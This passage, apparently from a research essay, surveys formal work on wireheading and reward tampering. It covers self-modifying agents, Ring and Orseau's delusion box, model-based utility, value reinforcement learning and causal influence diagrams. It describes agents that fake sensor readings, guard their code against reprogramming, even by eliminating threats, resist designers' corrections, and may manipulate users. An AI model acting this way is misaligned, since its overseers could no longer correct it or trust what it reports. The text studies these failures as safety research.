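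However, the theorem about realistic agents assumes an agent that already chooses by the realistic value function, and building one is the hard part. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that these agents perform well, because the realistic value function is expected utility measured by the original utility function. The theorem also leaves the agent's inputs unprotected, as with the prime counter. A realistic chess agent that values the reward arriving through the interface might still reprogram the board to report wins it had not earned.

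### What the proofs assume

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it and how. They call relaxing this assumption an important next step, since a real agent would have to learn these things and could not safely learn about a fatal change by trying it. A commenter on *Failures of an embodied AIXI* suggested that if the output of a computable version of AIXI were connected to its own source code, the agent would start without a good model of self-modification and would very probably replace itself with something useless.

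The step-by-step proof also assumes that the agent chooses perfectly, so choosing even a slightly worse successor would be a contradiction. But an agent with limited computing power may overlook a slight difference, and these errors can compound because each version chooses the next. If each version achieved 99% as much as the one before, the agent would achieve about 37% as much as the original after 100 rewrites.

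Work on agents that reason about themselves has not closed this gap. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, it cannot consider a world that contains a second AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct fix, an agent they call joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions and observations as one sequence. They proved that if an adversary picks the actions, joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment in which each observation copies the action before it. They do not know whether it would ever choose such actions itself. A small mathematical adjustment lets it learn any deterministic environment, even when an adversary picks the actions.

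Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, an earlier design that can reason about worlds containing agents as powerful as itself. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how it would treat repeated self-improvement. A real agent would rewrite itself largely to become smarter, which an agent with unlimited computing power has little need to do.

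The theorem assumes that observations do not depend on the agent's rewrites. This excludes the Simpleton Gambit, in which the environment inspects the agent's code and rewards it for having changed. A realistic agent that values reward should accept a large enough reward, since the deal is good by its present function. The theorem also considers only changes that the agent makes to itself. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, dropped that limit and described agents that the environment computes and can modify. In their most extreme version, the agent is just a collection of bits in the environment's memory. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

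Finally, the agent must be given the right utility function at the start, because a realistic agent will defend a wrong one just as firmly. A game that a commenter posted under Heinisch's essay shows how strong the motive to defend a utility function can be. The agent chooses A or B twice. Its present function gives 10 to the sequence AA, 1 to BB, 0 to BA and −1 to AB. Before the second choice, a program will swap the scores of AA and AB. If the agent opens with A, its altered self will follow with B, which is worth −1 by the present function. So the agent opens with B, its altered self chooses B again, and the result is worth 1. With its goal intact it would have had 10, so it should be willing to give up as much as 9 to stop the program from running. It would have the same motive if the program were a correction by its designers.

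Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a realistic agent may stop exploring. Learning systems often have to try actions that look inferior, in case their beliefs about the world are wrong. Under the agent's current beliefs, these actions lower expected utility, so the agent may rewrite itself to skip them.

### When one part outgrows the rest

The theorems treat an agent as a single thing that optimises a single quantity. In *Superintelligence and wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong considers an agent made of parts, only some of which become very capable. He imagines five modules, one each for interpreting evidence, suggesting plans, predicting what each plan would lead to, assigning values to the predictions, and making the decision.

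In an agent that maximises expected utility, the decision module normally just picks the plan with the highest value. Armstrong supposes that it becomes adept at predicting the valuation module's ratings and starts to act as though its own goal were high ratings. It could then choose actions that cause the valuation module to give inflated ratings later, or rewire that module, so the agent would wirehead even though the agent as a whole had a utility function about the world. The decision module would then have a reason to protect the altered valuation module, to keep the ratings high.

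A commenter asked why anyone would train the decision module to improve the ratings of *future* decisions, when its job is to make the current decision well. The commenter could not see how the problem would arise even if choosing a good action required a difficult search. The other modules also could not seize resources, because any plan to do so would go to the valuation module like every other plan.

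The objection holds for a module that only ranks the plans in front of it, because later ratings don't affect that ranking. Welch's argument failed for the same reason. But Armstrong's case shows how much the theorem about realistic agents assumes. His rogue module follows the hedonistic rule of valuing futures by the ratings that will exist in them. Designers might produce such a module unintentionally by training it on the total of its ratings over many decisions, even if the formula in the valuation module was realistic. Knowing that formula is therefore not enough to know what the whole agent optimises.

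Armstrong also describes a more mundane failure, in which a module's rough concepts break down once it can search through vastly more possibilities. A prediction module with a rough idea of what a human is might begin to find humans everywhere, and predict that rocks and waterfalls will answer questions. That would usually make the agent useless. A valuation module that broke down in the same way would be more dangerous, because the rest of the agent would competently pursue a goal that was close to random. The commenter saw this as the general engineering problem of parts that stop working together, and would not call it wireheading. That seems right, since no part of the agent is trying to raise a score by changing how it is measured.

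### Goals that are supposed to change

A value learner is an awkward case for the theorems because its designers want its goal to change as it learns. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning works by replacing the original utility function, a realistic agent will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that does not learn.

The sandwich drone example shows why. Suppose the drone assigns equal probability to its customer being at home or at work. One candidate utility function gives 1 for a delivery to the home, and the other gives 1 for a delivery to the office. Asking which is correct reduces utility by 0.1. If the drone scores plans with its current equal mixture of the two functions, flying straight to either address is worth 0.5. Asking first is worth only 0.4, because the current mixture still gives 0.5 for a delivery to either address and asking subtracts 0.1. So the drone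 doesn't ask, and it would be willing to delete the part of itself that might. If it scores plans with the mixture it will have *after* asking, asking first is worth 0.9, so it asks.

Yet scoring plans by a future function led the hedonistic agent to choose the constant one. Dewey's value learners avoid this by fixing in advance how probable each possible history makes each candidate function. For a complete history h, the agent multiplies each candidate's score U(h) by the probability of U given h, then adds up the results. The total depends only on h, so the agent has a single, unchanging utility function, and any apparent change of goal is only the arrival of new evidence. A realistic agent with that function has no reason to rewrite it or to stop learning, though it may still have reason to influence the evidence.

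Nobody can evaluate complete histories, so designers approximate, and the trouble then returns. Consider an agent that always counts only the next two steps. At step 2 it can take 5 points immediately or wait and receive 10 at step 3, and it will want to wait. But at step 1 it counts only steps 1 and 2, so it ignores the 10 points and wants its later self to take the 5. It therefore gains by rewriting that later self to count only one step. It does this while judging by its present function and predicting the results correctly, as a realistic agent should.

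This does not contradict the theorem. Hibbard and Everitt et al. both assume that the agent discounts the future by the same factor at every step, so its earlier and later selves agree on how to weigh one moment against another. A planning window that moves forward with the agent breaks that agreement. Another commenter on Heinisch's essay pointed out that AIXI has the same flaw if its horizon moves forward, since it plans as though its next self would look ahead only to the current endpoint. So a short planning horizon, though meant as a restriction, can give an agent able to modify itself a reason to do so.

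## Proofs about agents that can falsify what they observe

A realistic agent refuses to rewrite its utility function, but it may still feed that function false information. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered four agents that could control everything they observed, and concluded that three would deceive themselves in this way. The paper is the strongest formal support for the view that changing an agent's goal does not help avoid wireheading, although Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" backed by "arguments" because they could not rigorously prove each one.

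Tyler's planet-cooling machine, which can get very low readings by putting its thermometers in liquid nitrogen, is a good test of what they showed.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the world into two parts. The inner environment is the world as we normally think of it. Between it and the agent sits the delusion box, which can alter observations on their way in. At every step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a program, d, for the box to run. If the inner environment sends out the observation oᵉ, the agent receives:

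*o = d(oᵉ)*

The box starts with a program that passes every observation through unchanged. In Tyler's example, oᵉ is what the thermometers would show in the open air, and the nitrogen acts as a program that returns −196°C whatever the weather.

The inner environment cannot read the program, so it cannot penalise the agent for what the program contains. All four agents are variants of AIXI that differ only in their utility functions and in how much weight they give to each future step. None knows about the box at first, but Ring and Orseau assume each has explored enough to be as confident as necessary that it exists.

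### Four agents and their reasons

The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is that reward. It can program the box to report 1 for ever. Let P be the probability it gives to the box being real, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box is real but it doesn't use it. Using the box gives an expected reward of more than P per step. Leaving it alone gives less than P × r̄ + (1 − P), even assuming full reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. That threshold is two-thirds if the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without using the box, and about 91% if it expects 0.9.

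The goal-seeking agent scores 1 when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of that score. Suppose that three cold readings in a row count as success, and that cooling the planet takes ten steps. Cooling the planet is then worth 1/1,024. The box can supply the three readings in three steps, which is worth at least P × 1/8, so faking them is better if P exceeds 1/128. This argument depends on faking being quicker. If cooling the planet also took three steps, the argument would give the agent no reason to use the box.

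The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. A thermometer in liquid nitrogen is much easier to predict than the weather. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will make fewer mistakes in learning that its world contains *some* delusion box than in learning exactly which world it is in, since the first conclusion is much less specific. Once it has learned that the box exists, it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence and stops observing anything it might fail to predict.

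The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many worlds as it can. Its utility rises as the total prior probability of the worlds that fit its history falls. It learns most from observations it did not expect, and nothing about the inner environment from the output of a program it wrote itself. It has to let real observations through to tell one world with a delusion box from another.

Ring and Orseau argue only that a version of the agent that plans with full knowledge of its environment will not use the box *consistently*. They expect a version that has to learn about its environment to behave similarly.

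They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent would be of little use to Tyler, because it would have a reason to keep the thermometers working but none to cool the planet. It might even heat the planet if that taught it more.

### Protecting the delusion

The reward-seeking agent can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of each observation alone, so it still sees what is happening around it. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau think this is closer to what drugs do to people.

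The difference matters in the second half of their paper, where the environment can read and change the agent's code. They introduce a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step if its code is still in its original form. They then consider a simplified case in which the reward-seeking agent can turn only into a "simpleton" that makes the box report zero reward. The reward-seeking agent can give itself full reward at every step while its code is intact, but gets nothing once its code changes. Its best policy is therefore the same as the survival agent's.

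A planet-cooling machine of this kind would ignore the climate but guard against anyone who might reprogram it. One likely plan for the goal-seeking agent is to reach a safe position before using the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might hide, negotiate or eliminate threats. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it must look at the world to stay safe, and looking leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but it needs more than survival because an intact agent can still run out of things to learn.

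This weakens the case for relying on restriction alone, because a barrier around the thermometers has to withstand an agent that benefits from getting past it and then from disabling the people who might restore it.

### Which goals the result covers

The three goals that lead to delusion are all defined over what the agent observes, and an observation gets the same score whether the world or the agent's own program produced it. Ring and Orseau define the goal-seeking agent's utility on observations alone and leave out its actions, even though programming the box is one of them.

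The knowledge-seeking agent's utility also depends on its history. A goal defined over an agent's history can therefore still work when the agent has access to a delusion box, provided the agent cannot satisfy the goal with observations it fabricated. Most useful goals do not meet this condition if they refer only to observations, because an agent that knows which observations count as success can fabricate them.

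The result does not cover goals about the state of the world, or goals that use the record of the agent's actions to discount faked observations. It also differs from the theorems about agents that rewrite their own goals, because all four agents keep their original utility functions when they meet the box. Ring and Orseau note that nothing would prevent Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which changes its code only after proving the change is useful, from using the box either. If its utility function rewards cold readings, nitrogen is useful by that standard.

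### Hibbard's answer

Hibbard replied in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent should calculate utility in two steps. It first infers a model of its environment from the whole history of its actions and observations. The model includes things the agent cannot see directly. It then applies its utility function to the internal states of the model. If h is the history, M the model inferred from it and z a possible state of M, the calculation is:

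*utility of h = the sum, over all states z, of U(z) × P(z given h and M)*

If the history shows that the agent put the thermometers in nitrogen, a reading of −196°C is no evidence that the planet has cooled.

Suppose the planet's average temperature is 15°C. The machine has learned a model with two hidden quantities, the planet's temperature and whether the thermometers are in liquid nitrogen. In this model, the thermometers show the planet's temperature in the open air and −196°C in liquid nitrogen. The designers set U(z) to minus the planet's temperature, so each degree of cooling adds one point.

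The machine can build sunshades, which have an 80% chance of lowering the temperature to 14°C and otherwise leave it at 15°C. The expected temperature with sunshades is 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 15, or 14.2°C. The machine can also immerse the thermometers, or do both.

| Plan | Expected reading | Expected temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Build sunshades | 14.2°C | 14.2°C |
| Immerse the thermometers | −196°C | 15°C |
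| Do both | −196°C | 14.2°C |

A machine that minimises thermometer readings will immerse the thermometers in liquid nitrogen and has no reason to build sunshades. A machine with Hibbard's kind of utility function prefers building sunshades to immersing the thermometers, because its model predicts that immersing them won't cool the planet. However, it is indifferent between building sunshades alone and doing both.

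Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, prove a simple version of this result for an agent that makes a single decision. They split each state of the world into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion, which is whatever the agent's sensors do to the signal. If the utility function u depends only on the inner state, the value of an action a is:

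*V(a) = the sum, over all inner states, of P(inner state given a) × u(inner state)*

The agent gains nothing from fooling itself, because two states that differ only in their delusion have the same utility. It can therefore add their probabilities together and ignore the difference.

The theorem shows that the agent has no reason to delude itself, but not that it has a reason to avoid doing so, which is why two plans tie in the table. An agent that has to act repeatedly usually does have a reason to avoid it. If the sunshades fail, the machine needs to find out so that it can try something else, and it can't learn this from frozen thermometers. Everitt and Hutter point out that altering a signal can never make it more informative.

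Hibbard also appeals to his own motives in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, explaining that he avoids methamphetamine because addiction would change what he values. The delusion box does not change an agent's values, so Everitt and Hutter's comparison with Robert Nozick's experience machine is a closer analogy. The machine gives its user the most pleasant delusions possible but makes the user useless to the real world. Everitt and Hutter say that a reward-seeking agent would enter it and an agent with a utility function over states would not.

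### A goal about the world that still favours delusion

Thermometers are part of the world, so a complete description of the world includes what they read. A utility function can therefore apply to states of the world and still reward the agent for fooling itself. Everitt and Hutter give an example:

*u(s) = dₛ(u′(s))*

Here s is a state of the world, u′(s) is the reward an honest evaluator would give for it, and dₛ is the function the agent's sensors apply to that reward in state s. So u(s) is the reward that reaches the agent. This agent models the world correctly and judges every plan by its present utility function, but it most prefers states in which the sensors report 1 whatever reward the evaluator gives. The agent that valued the prime counter had the same fault.

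Everitt and Hutter's theorem therefore requires that utility not depend on the delusion. They report that Hibbard considers his model-based functions different in spirit from theirs, but they think a similar argument protects both. The condition is harder to guarantee if the agent must learn its utility function from rewards, because a function like the one above fits any rewards the agent receives.

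They also prove a weaker result for utility functions that nearly meet the condition. If no delusion can change the machine's score by more than the equivalent of 0.1°C, the machine will give up at most 0.1°C of real cooling to delude itself. That incentive is weak, but it would be enough to break the tie in the table in favour of doing both, unless the machine expected to lose more by no longer knowing the temperature.

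Everitt and Hutter tentatively suggest building such a function by applying the same small calculation to every part of the agent's representation of the world and adding up the results. A machine whose goal covered the temperature of every patch of land, sea and air would treat its frozen thermometers as a few litres of cold matter on a warm planet. This works only if the representation is laid out much like the real world, people value all its parts roughly equally, and the delusion affects only a small part of it. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether such constructions are necessary.

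### Finding the temperature in the model

In the worked example, the model had a quantity labelled as the planet's temperature, but a learned model might not. Everitt and Hutter warn that writing a good utility function may be very hard if the agent represents the world in a form its designers cannot read, as a neural network does. Heinisch says that describing the patterns we value is strictly harder than supplying rewards.

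Designers could instead train the agent to recognise the right quantity from examples. But if the thermometers were in the open air in every example, their readings would fit the examples as well as the temperature itself. *Embedded Agency* raises this problem for agents that must identify people in order to learn what they want. It warns that object recognition that is only decent by statistical standards could lead back to wireheading. A recogniser that is accurate in ordinary cases can still fail in the unusual ones an agent creates while searching for a high score.

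Even a correct choice may not last, because the agent's model of the world can change. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. Its goal now refers to something its model does not contain, so it cannot plan until it translates the goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things a model treats as real.

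In an ontological crisis, an agent's goal loses its meaning because its model of the world has changed. An agent whose goal is about its observations, such as AIXI, avoids this because the possible observations stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because a reward is only a proxy for changes in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces it. Designers must therefore choose between a goal about temperature readings, which are easy to fake, and a goal about the temperature itself, which is hard to fake but may lose its meaning when the agent learns more.

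De Blanc proposes a way to translate such goals. Suppose U scores the states of the old model, and φ turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The agent can then score a new state by translating it with φ and applying U. To find φ, a program looks for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce, as closely as possible, the other's predictions about what each action will do and what the agent will observe.

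He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best translation from ten runs matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, and split the middle position almost equally between the two old inner positions. The agent still wanted to stand at the right end and nowhere else, as most people would expect.

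The thermometer example is a harder test. Suppose the old model has two states, a warm planet with high readings and a cold planet with low ones. The new model adds a third, in which the planet is warm but the thermometers are in nitrogen and give low readings. In the old model, only a cold planet gives low readings. A translation that reproduces the readings must therefore treat the nitrogen state as at least partly a cold planet, so the machine gets credit for it under the translated goal. The corridor example does not have this problem, because discovering a fifth position does not reveal a way to falsify what the agent sees.

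De Blanc presented his method as a starting point. It covers only models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. But agents need some such method for more than changes in their models of physics. *Embedded Agency* explains that an agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. It has to use simplified models at several levels of description, and the planet's average temperature exists only at the higher levels. Such an agent should expect to revise its models, and each revision may change what its goal refers to.

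### Mistaken models

An agent can also have the right goal and be wrong about the world. Hibbard accepts that his approach needs an accurate model, but replies that an inaccurate one will cause much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, if he mistook the pistol on his table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

That is a fair reply to the charge that his agents want to deceive themselves, but it is less reassuring about whether they will do their jobs. Suppose the machine sprays a reflective coating over large areas, including its weather stations, without realising that the coating cools the instruments much more than the ground. The readings fall sharply, so the machine concludes that the planet is cooling and sprays more. It did not intend to falsify anything, but its designers get low readings and a warm planet, as they would from a machine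 that chose nitrogen. Searching through more plans can make such errors more likely, since the plan that looks best may be one whose effects the model has overestimated.

Everitt and Hutter exclude such cases by assuming that an agent's sensors stay accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with them. They think accidents are unlikely because an agent usually has to make a deliberate effort to delude itself. That seems reasonable for a chess program with a well-made interface, but less so for a machine whose job is to alter the environment its sensors are in.

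An agent that cares about the real temperature has good reason to correct its model, and a restriction could help it do so. If people kept a second set of thermometers that the agent could not affect, it could use their readings to discover its mistake.

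## Proofs about agents that learn their goal from feedback

The agents in the last two sections' proofs start with a goal that somebody has written, but for many tasks nobody can write one. Everitt and Hutter give the example of making people happy, which is too vague to write as a formula. Designers can instead have the agent learn its goal from feedback, such as rewards, demonstrations or corrections. But such an agent, like Dewey's value learners, may have a reason to tamper with that feedback.

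### What faulty feedback can teach

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that an agent can learn nothing about its true goal from rewards unless its designers assume something about how the rewards can go wrong. In the paper's model, every state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The paper measures failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew everything from the start.

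The theorem shows that if any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, where each state's true reward is 1 minus its true reward in the original. The mirror world's corruption function offsets this change, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds.

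Suppose the robot has ten hours and observes a reward of 1 for each hour in the shower and 0.7 for each hour of baking cakes. In one world, the shower is really worth 0 and baking 0.7. In the mirror world, the shower is worth 1 and baking 0.3. A robot that bakes all day loses nothing in the first world but 7 points in the second, and the losses are reversed for a robot that showers all day. If it divides its time equally, it loses 3.5 points in either world, which is half of 7, and any other division loses more than that in one of the two worlds.

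The result is unsurprising, as its authors say, because unlimited corruption breaks any connection between observed and true rewards. But it means that every positive result about learning from rewards must assume something about the feedback. Agents that used Bayesian reasoning to allow for corruption could still suffer almost the maximum regret under milder conditions, where the designers could guarantee that some states were free of corruption and limit how many others were corrupt, and the agent could never get trapped. Richer data, such as feedback about situations other than the one the agent is in, worked better in some cases. The later method of decoupled approval also uses this idea.

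### Reward as evidence

An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to maximise reward. In Everitt and Hutter's alternative, value reinforcement learning, the agent treats reward as evidence about a hidden utility function. A judge scores the state of the world according to that function, but the agent sees the score only through its own sensors, which it may have rigged.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. B describes what will happen, including how likely an action a is to lead to a state s, and how likely a reward r is to arrive in that state. C describes what the reward means. It gives each candidate utility function u a probability of being the true one, and updates that probability when a reward arrives. The value of an action is:

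*V(a) = the sum, over all s, r and u, of B(s given a) × B(r given s) × C(u given s and r) × u(s)*

Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent using only this formula makes the same choices as a plain reward maximiser. When the agent receives reward r in state s, it rules out every candidate that would have given s a different score. The remaining candidates all give s a score of r, so the expected utility of s is also r.

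They illustrate the problem with a chess agent that is unsure whether it is supposed to win or lose. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss at −1, and 1/3 to one that scores a loss at 1. Both score a neutral outcome at 0. The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the second function gives a loss that score, so the agent predicts that it will become certain it was meant to lose, and it values this plan at 1. It therefore prefers the plan to a neutral outcome, even though it currently thinks that losing is probably bad.

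Everitt and Hutter prevent this by limiting which actions the agent may consider. It may take an action only if its two sets of beliefs predict the same rewards in every state that the action could lead to:

*B(r given s) = C(r given s)*

Here C(r given s) is the total probability of the candidates that score s at r. If the chess agent loses with an honest sensor, B and C both assign probability 1/3 to a reward of 1. If it loses with a rigged sensor, B rises to 1 while C stays at 1/3, so the rule forbids the plan to rig it.

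Under this rule, the agent cannot choose an action because of what the action will make it believe about its goal. Averaged over all the rewards that might arrive, the probability of each candidate goal is the same after the reward as before, though the agent can still learn from the reward that does arrive. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge, where seeing milk should tell you whether there is any, but deciding to look should not. Rigging the sensor is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door.

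Their main theorem is that, for the actions the rule permits, the value formula reduces to:

*V(a) = the sum, over all s and u, of B(s given a) × C(u) × u(s)*

An outcome's value no longer depends on the reward, only on the state of the world and the agent's current beliefs about its goal. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the chess agent prefers the neutral outcome.

### What the theorem needs

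The theorem requires that B and C agree whenever the sensors are accurate and that the agent has at least one permitted action. It covers only a single decision. As with a fixed utility function, the candidate utility functions must not assign value to a faked reward.

In return, the designers only need to compare two probabilities, without listing the actions that count as tampering or finding the sensors in the agent's model of the world. But they must supply a C that matches B, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this reliably. They suggest finding a few situations in which the sensors are certain to be accurate, and calculating which C would produce the rewards that B predicts there.

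They tried this in a small simulation with ten candidate utility functions and seven levels of reward. The agent could choose among 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor settings. One setting was honest, one reversed the sign of the reward, one always reported the minimum and one always reported the maximum. A reward maximiser always chose the setting that reported the maximum. The other agent recovered C accurately from two honest states, and under most settings of the simulation the rule left it only honest states to choose from. This confirms the algebra more than it tests the method, because the agent could move to any state and the true utility function was guaranteed to be among the ten.

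The rule also checks only that the rewards look right on average. If the chess agent's two candidates were equally likely, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would pass, and the agent would learn the opposite of the truth. The theorem implies that the agent has no motive to install such a sensor, but the rule would not stop it from installing one by accident.

Value reinforcement learning combines the two remedies. The new goal alone does not remove the motive to wirehead, since without the rule the agent is equivalent to a reward maximiser. The protection comes from the rule, which restricts actions using the agent's predictions rather than a physical barrier. Better predictions should make the restriction more exact. However, an agent that acts repeatedly might find a permitted action that later removes the rule. Everitt and Hutter leave repeated decisions to later work and ask whether their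 result can be combined with results on self-modification.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find out which designs give an agent a motive for reward tampering. In these diagrams, a square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for something the agent is trying to maximise, and a circle for anything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow leading into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

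An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. For a standard reinforcement learner, two of these paths are:

- action 1 → state of the world 2 → reward 2
- action 1 → reward function 2 → reward 2

The numbers refer to time steps. The agent earns reward on the first path by changing the world, as its designers intended, and on the second by changing how the world is scored.

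Some items affect the rewards only through the agent's later decisions. Such an item can help the agent only by providing information, so the agent's only possible reason to influence it is to make it more informative. For example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella gains from a more accurate weather forecast but not from a sunnier one.

A missing path in the diagram proves that the agent has no motive. The agent may still have no motive when the path is present, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

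Everitt and colleagues apply this method to a small grid world containing rocks and diamonds. The agent should push diamonds into a goal area. Its reward function initially rewards rocks instead, but a user corrects it if the agent visits the user's square. Two other squares let the agent change the scores for rocks and diamonds itself. A standard reinforcement learner that plans perfectly will set both scores to 1 and then collect everything.

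### Removing the path

One way to break the second path is to have the agent judge future states by its current reward function. That function existed before the agent chose its action, so no arrow leads from the action to it. Dewey offered Welch this defence, which has two versions.

In the first, the agent foresees that a change to its reward function would change its later behaviour. Its action can therefore still affect states it cares about now by a longer path, through the next reward function and then its next action. Under the assumptions described below, its only motive regarding the reward function is to preserve it. This is the realistic agent from the proofs about self-modification. In the grid world, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks.

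In the second version, the agent plans as though it will always follow its current reward function, even if that function changes. This removes the longer path too, so the agent has no reason either to change its reward function or to protect it. In the grid world, it does not avoid the user, who corrects its reward function, and it gathers diamonds. The ignorant agent was also indifferent, which seemed like a weakness when the agent might damage a good goal by accident. Here indifference is useful because the goal is wrong and needs correcting. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

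An agent that ignores future corrections cannot prepare for them. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that do plan for them, but whose learning process they cannot influence. They describe two ways to build one:

- **Direct learning.** The agent tries to maximise the reward function that the user really intends, which it never sees, and treats what the user says or does as evidence about it. The user's feedback then affects the agent's rewards only through the agent's own decisions, so the agent wants the feedback to be informative.
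- **Counterfactual learning.** The agent predicts which reward function it would have been given if it had followed some fixed, safe policy, and maximises that one. Nothing it really does can change the answer. In the grid world, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent works out that the user would have told it to gather diamonds, and does so.

Direct and counterfactual learning both give the agent a motive to seek information. This is usually good, but Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might forcefully interrogate the user. A direct learner also needs its designers to specify how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants. The agent cannot learn this from data, because it never observes the intended reward function. If the designers get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. A counterfactual learner may ignore a valid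 correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

| Design | Behaviour in the grid world | Motive that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise observed reward | Sets both scores to 1, collects rocks and diamonds | To tamper with the reward function |
| Current reward function, foreseeing changes | Avoids the user, gathers rocks | To prevent correction |
| Current reward function, ignoring changes | Accepts correction, gathers diamonds | None regarding the reward function |
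| Direct learning | Goes straight to the user, then gathers diamonds | To get more information from the user |
| Counterfactual learning | Predicts the correction, gathers diamonds | To learn what the correction would have been |

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions for a learning process. The process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy cannot change, on average, which reward function it learns. It is uninfluenceable if learning consists only of discovering facts about the environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the reverse holds if the agent considers a rich enough set of possible environments.

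The sandwich drone shows the difference. Suppose the customer is equally likely to be at home or at the office. If the drone picks its goal by tossing a coin instead of asking, it still ends up with each goal half the time, so it has not rigged the process in favour of the easier delivery. But its new goal does not depend on where the customer is. The chess agent's reversed sensor was a similar case. Everitt and colleagues also point out that even an agent that cannot influence what it will learn may use undesirable methods to learn it faster.

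### Rewards based on beliefs

These designs protect the reward function but not the observations fed into it. In a second version of the grid world, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to part of its camera lens, and its reward depends on how many diamonds the camera shows in the goal area. To address this problem, Everitt and colleagues turn to Hibbard's proposal that the reward function should score the agent's beliefs about the world. The agent knows where the pictures came from, so it need not believe that they show real diamonds in the goal area.

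They also describe a problem that arises when the agent's model of the world changes. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and an updated model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would reward the opposite behaviour when applied to the second. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent updates to its model, much as the realistic agent resists correction. An agent that ignores future changes to its model has no reason to do so.

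Removing that motive is not enough, because the reward function must also map the agent's beliefs to the right rewards. Otherwise, the agent could score highly by getting into a state of belief that the function wrongly rewards. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that belief-based rewards solve the problem only if the function can determine from the agent's beliefs whether the agent has completed the task. They conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, an agent that has these rewards and ignores future changes to its reward function has no motive for either kind of tampering.

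### Safety at any level of capability

Everitt and colleagues claim that, for reward tampering, their designs are "robust to arbitrary increases in agent capability". They reason that intelligence helps an agent find ways to achieve its goal but does not add a new path to the diagram.

The claim depends on the diagram leaving out the right arrows. For agents that use their current reward function, Everitt and colleagues make three assumptions:

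1. The reward function is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise the agent might rewrite it to persuade others that it intends to cooperate.
2. The reward function reveals nothing about how the world works. Otherwise an agent that foresees changes might alter its function to see how the user reacts. An agent that ignores changes does not need this assumption.
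3. Each reward depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function will be in force at the time.

They accept that these assumptions may not fully hold in many settings, and recommend judging each case separately. The claim holds for any agent that the diagram describes correctly, but making an agent more capable can make the diagram wrong. Nobody has much reason to inspect the reward function of a robot in a grid world, but people would want to inspect that of a very powerful system, and would treat the system differently depending on what they found. The function would no longer be private. Direct learning has a similar weakness, because it treats what the user really wants as fixed. An agent persuasive enough to change what the user wants would have a path from its actions to its goal that the diagram omits.

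The diagrams also describe what designers set an agent to maximise. Everitt and colleagues explicitly set aside the possibility that training produces a system that pursues something else. Their designs do not supply a good reward function to begin with, and had yet to be turned into practical algorithms.

### The signal and what it stands for

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that feedback can never show an agent that the thing it stands for matters and the feedback itself does not. Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that shows how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward.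 The agent considers two hypotheses:

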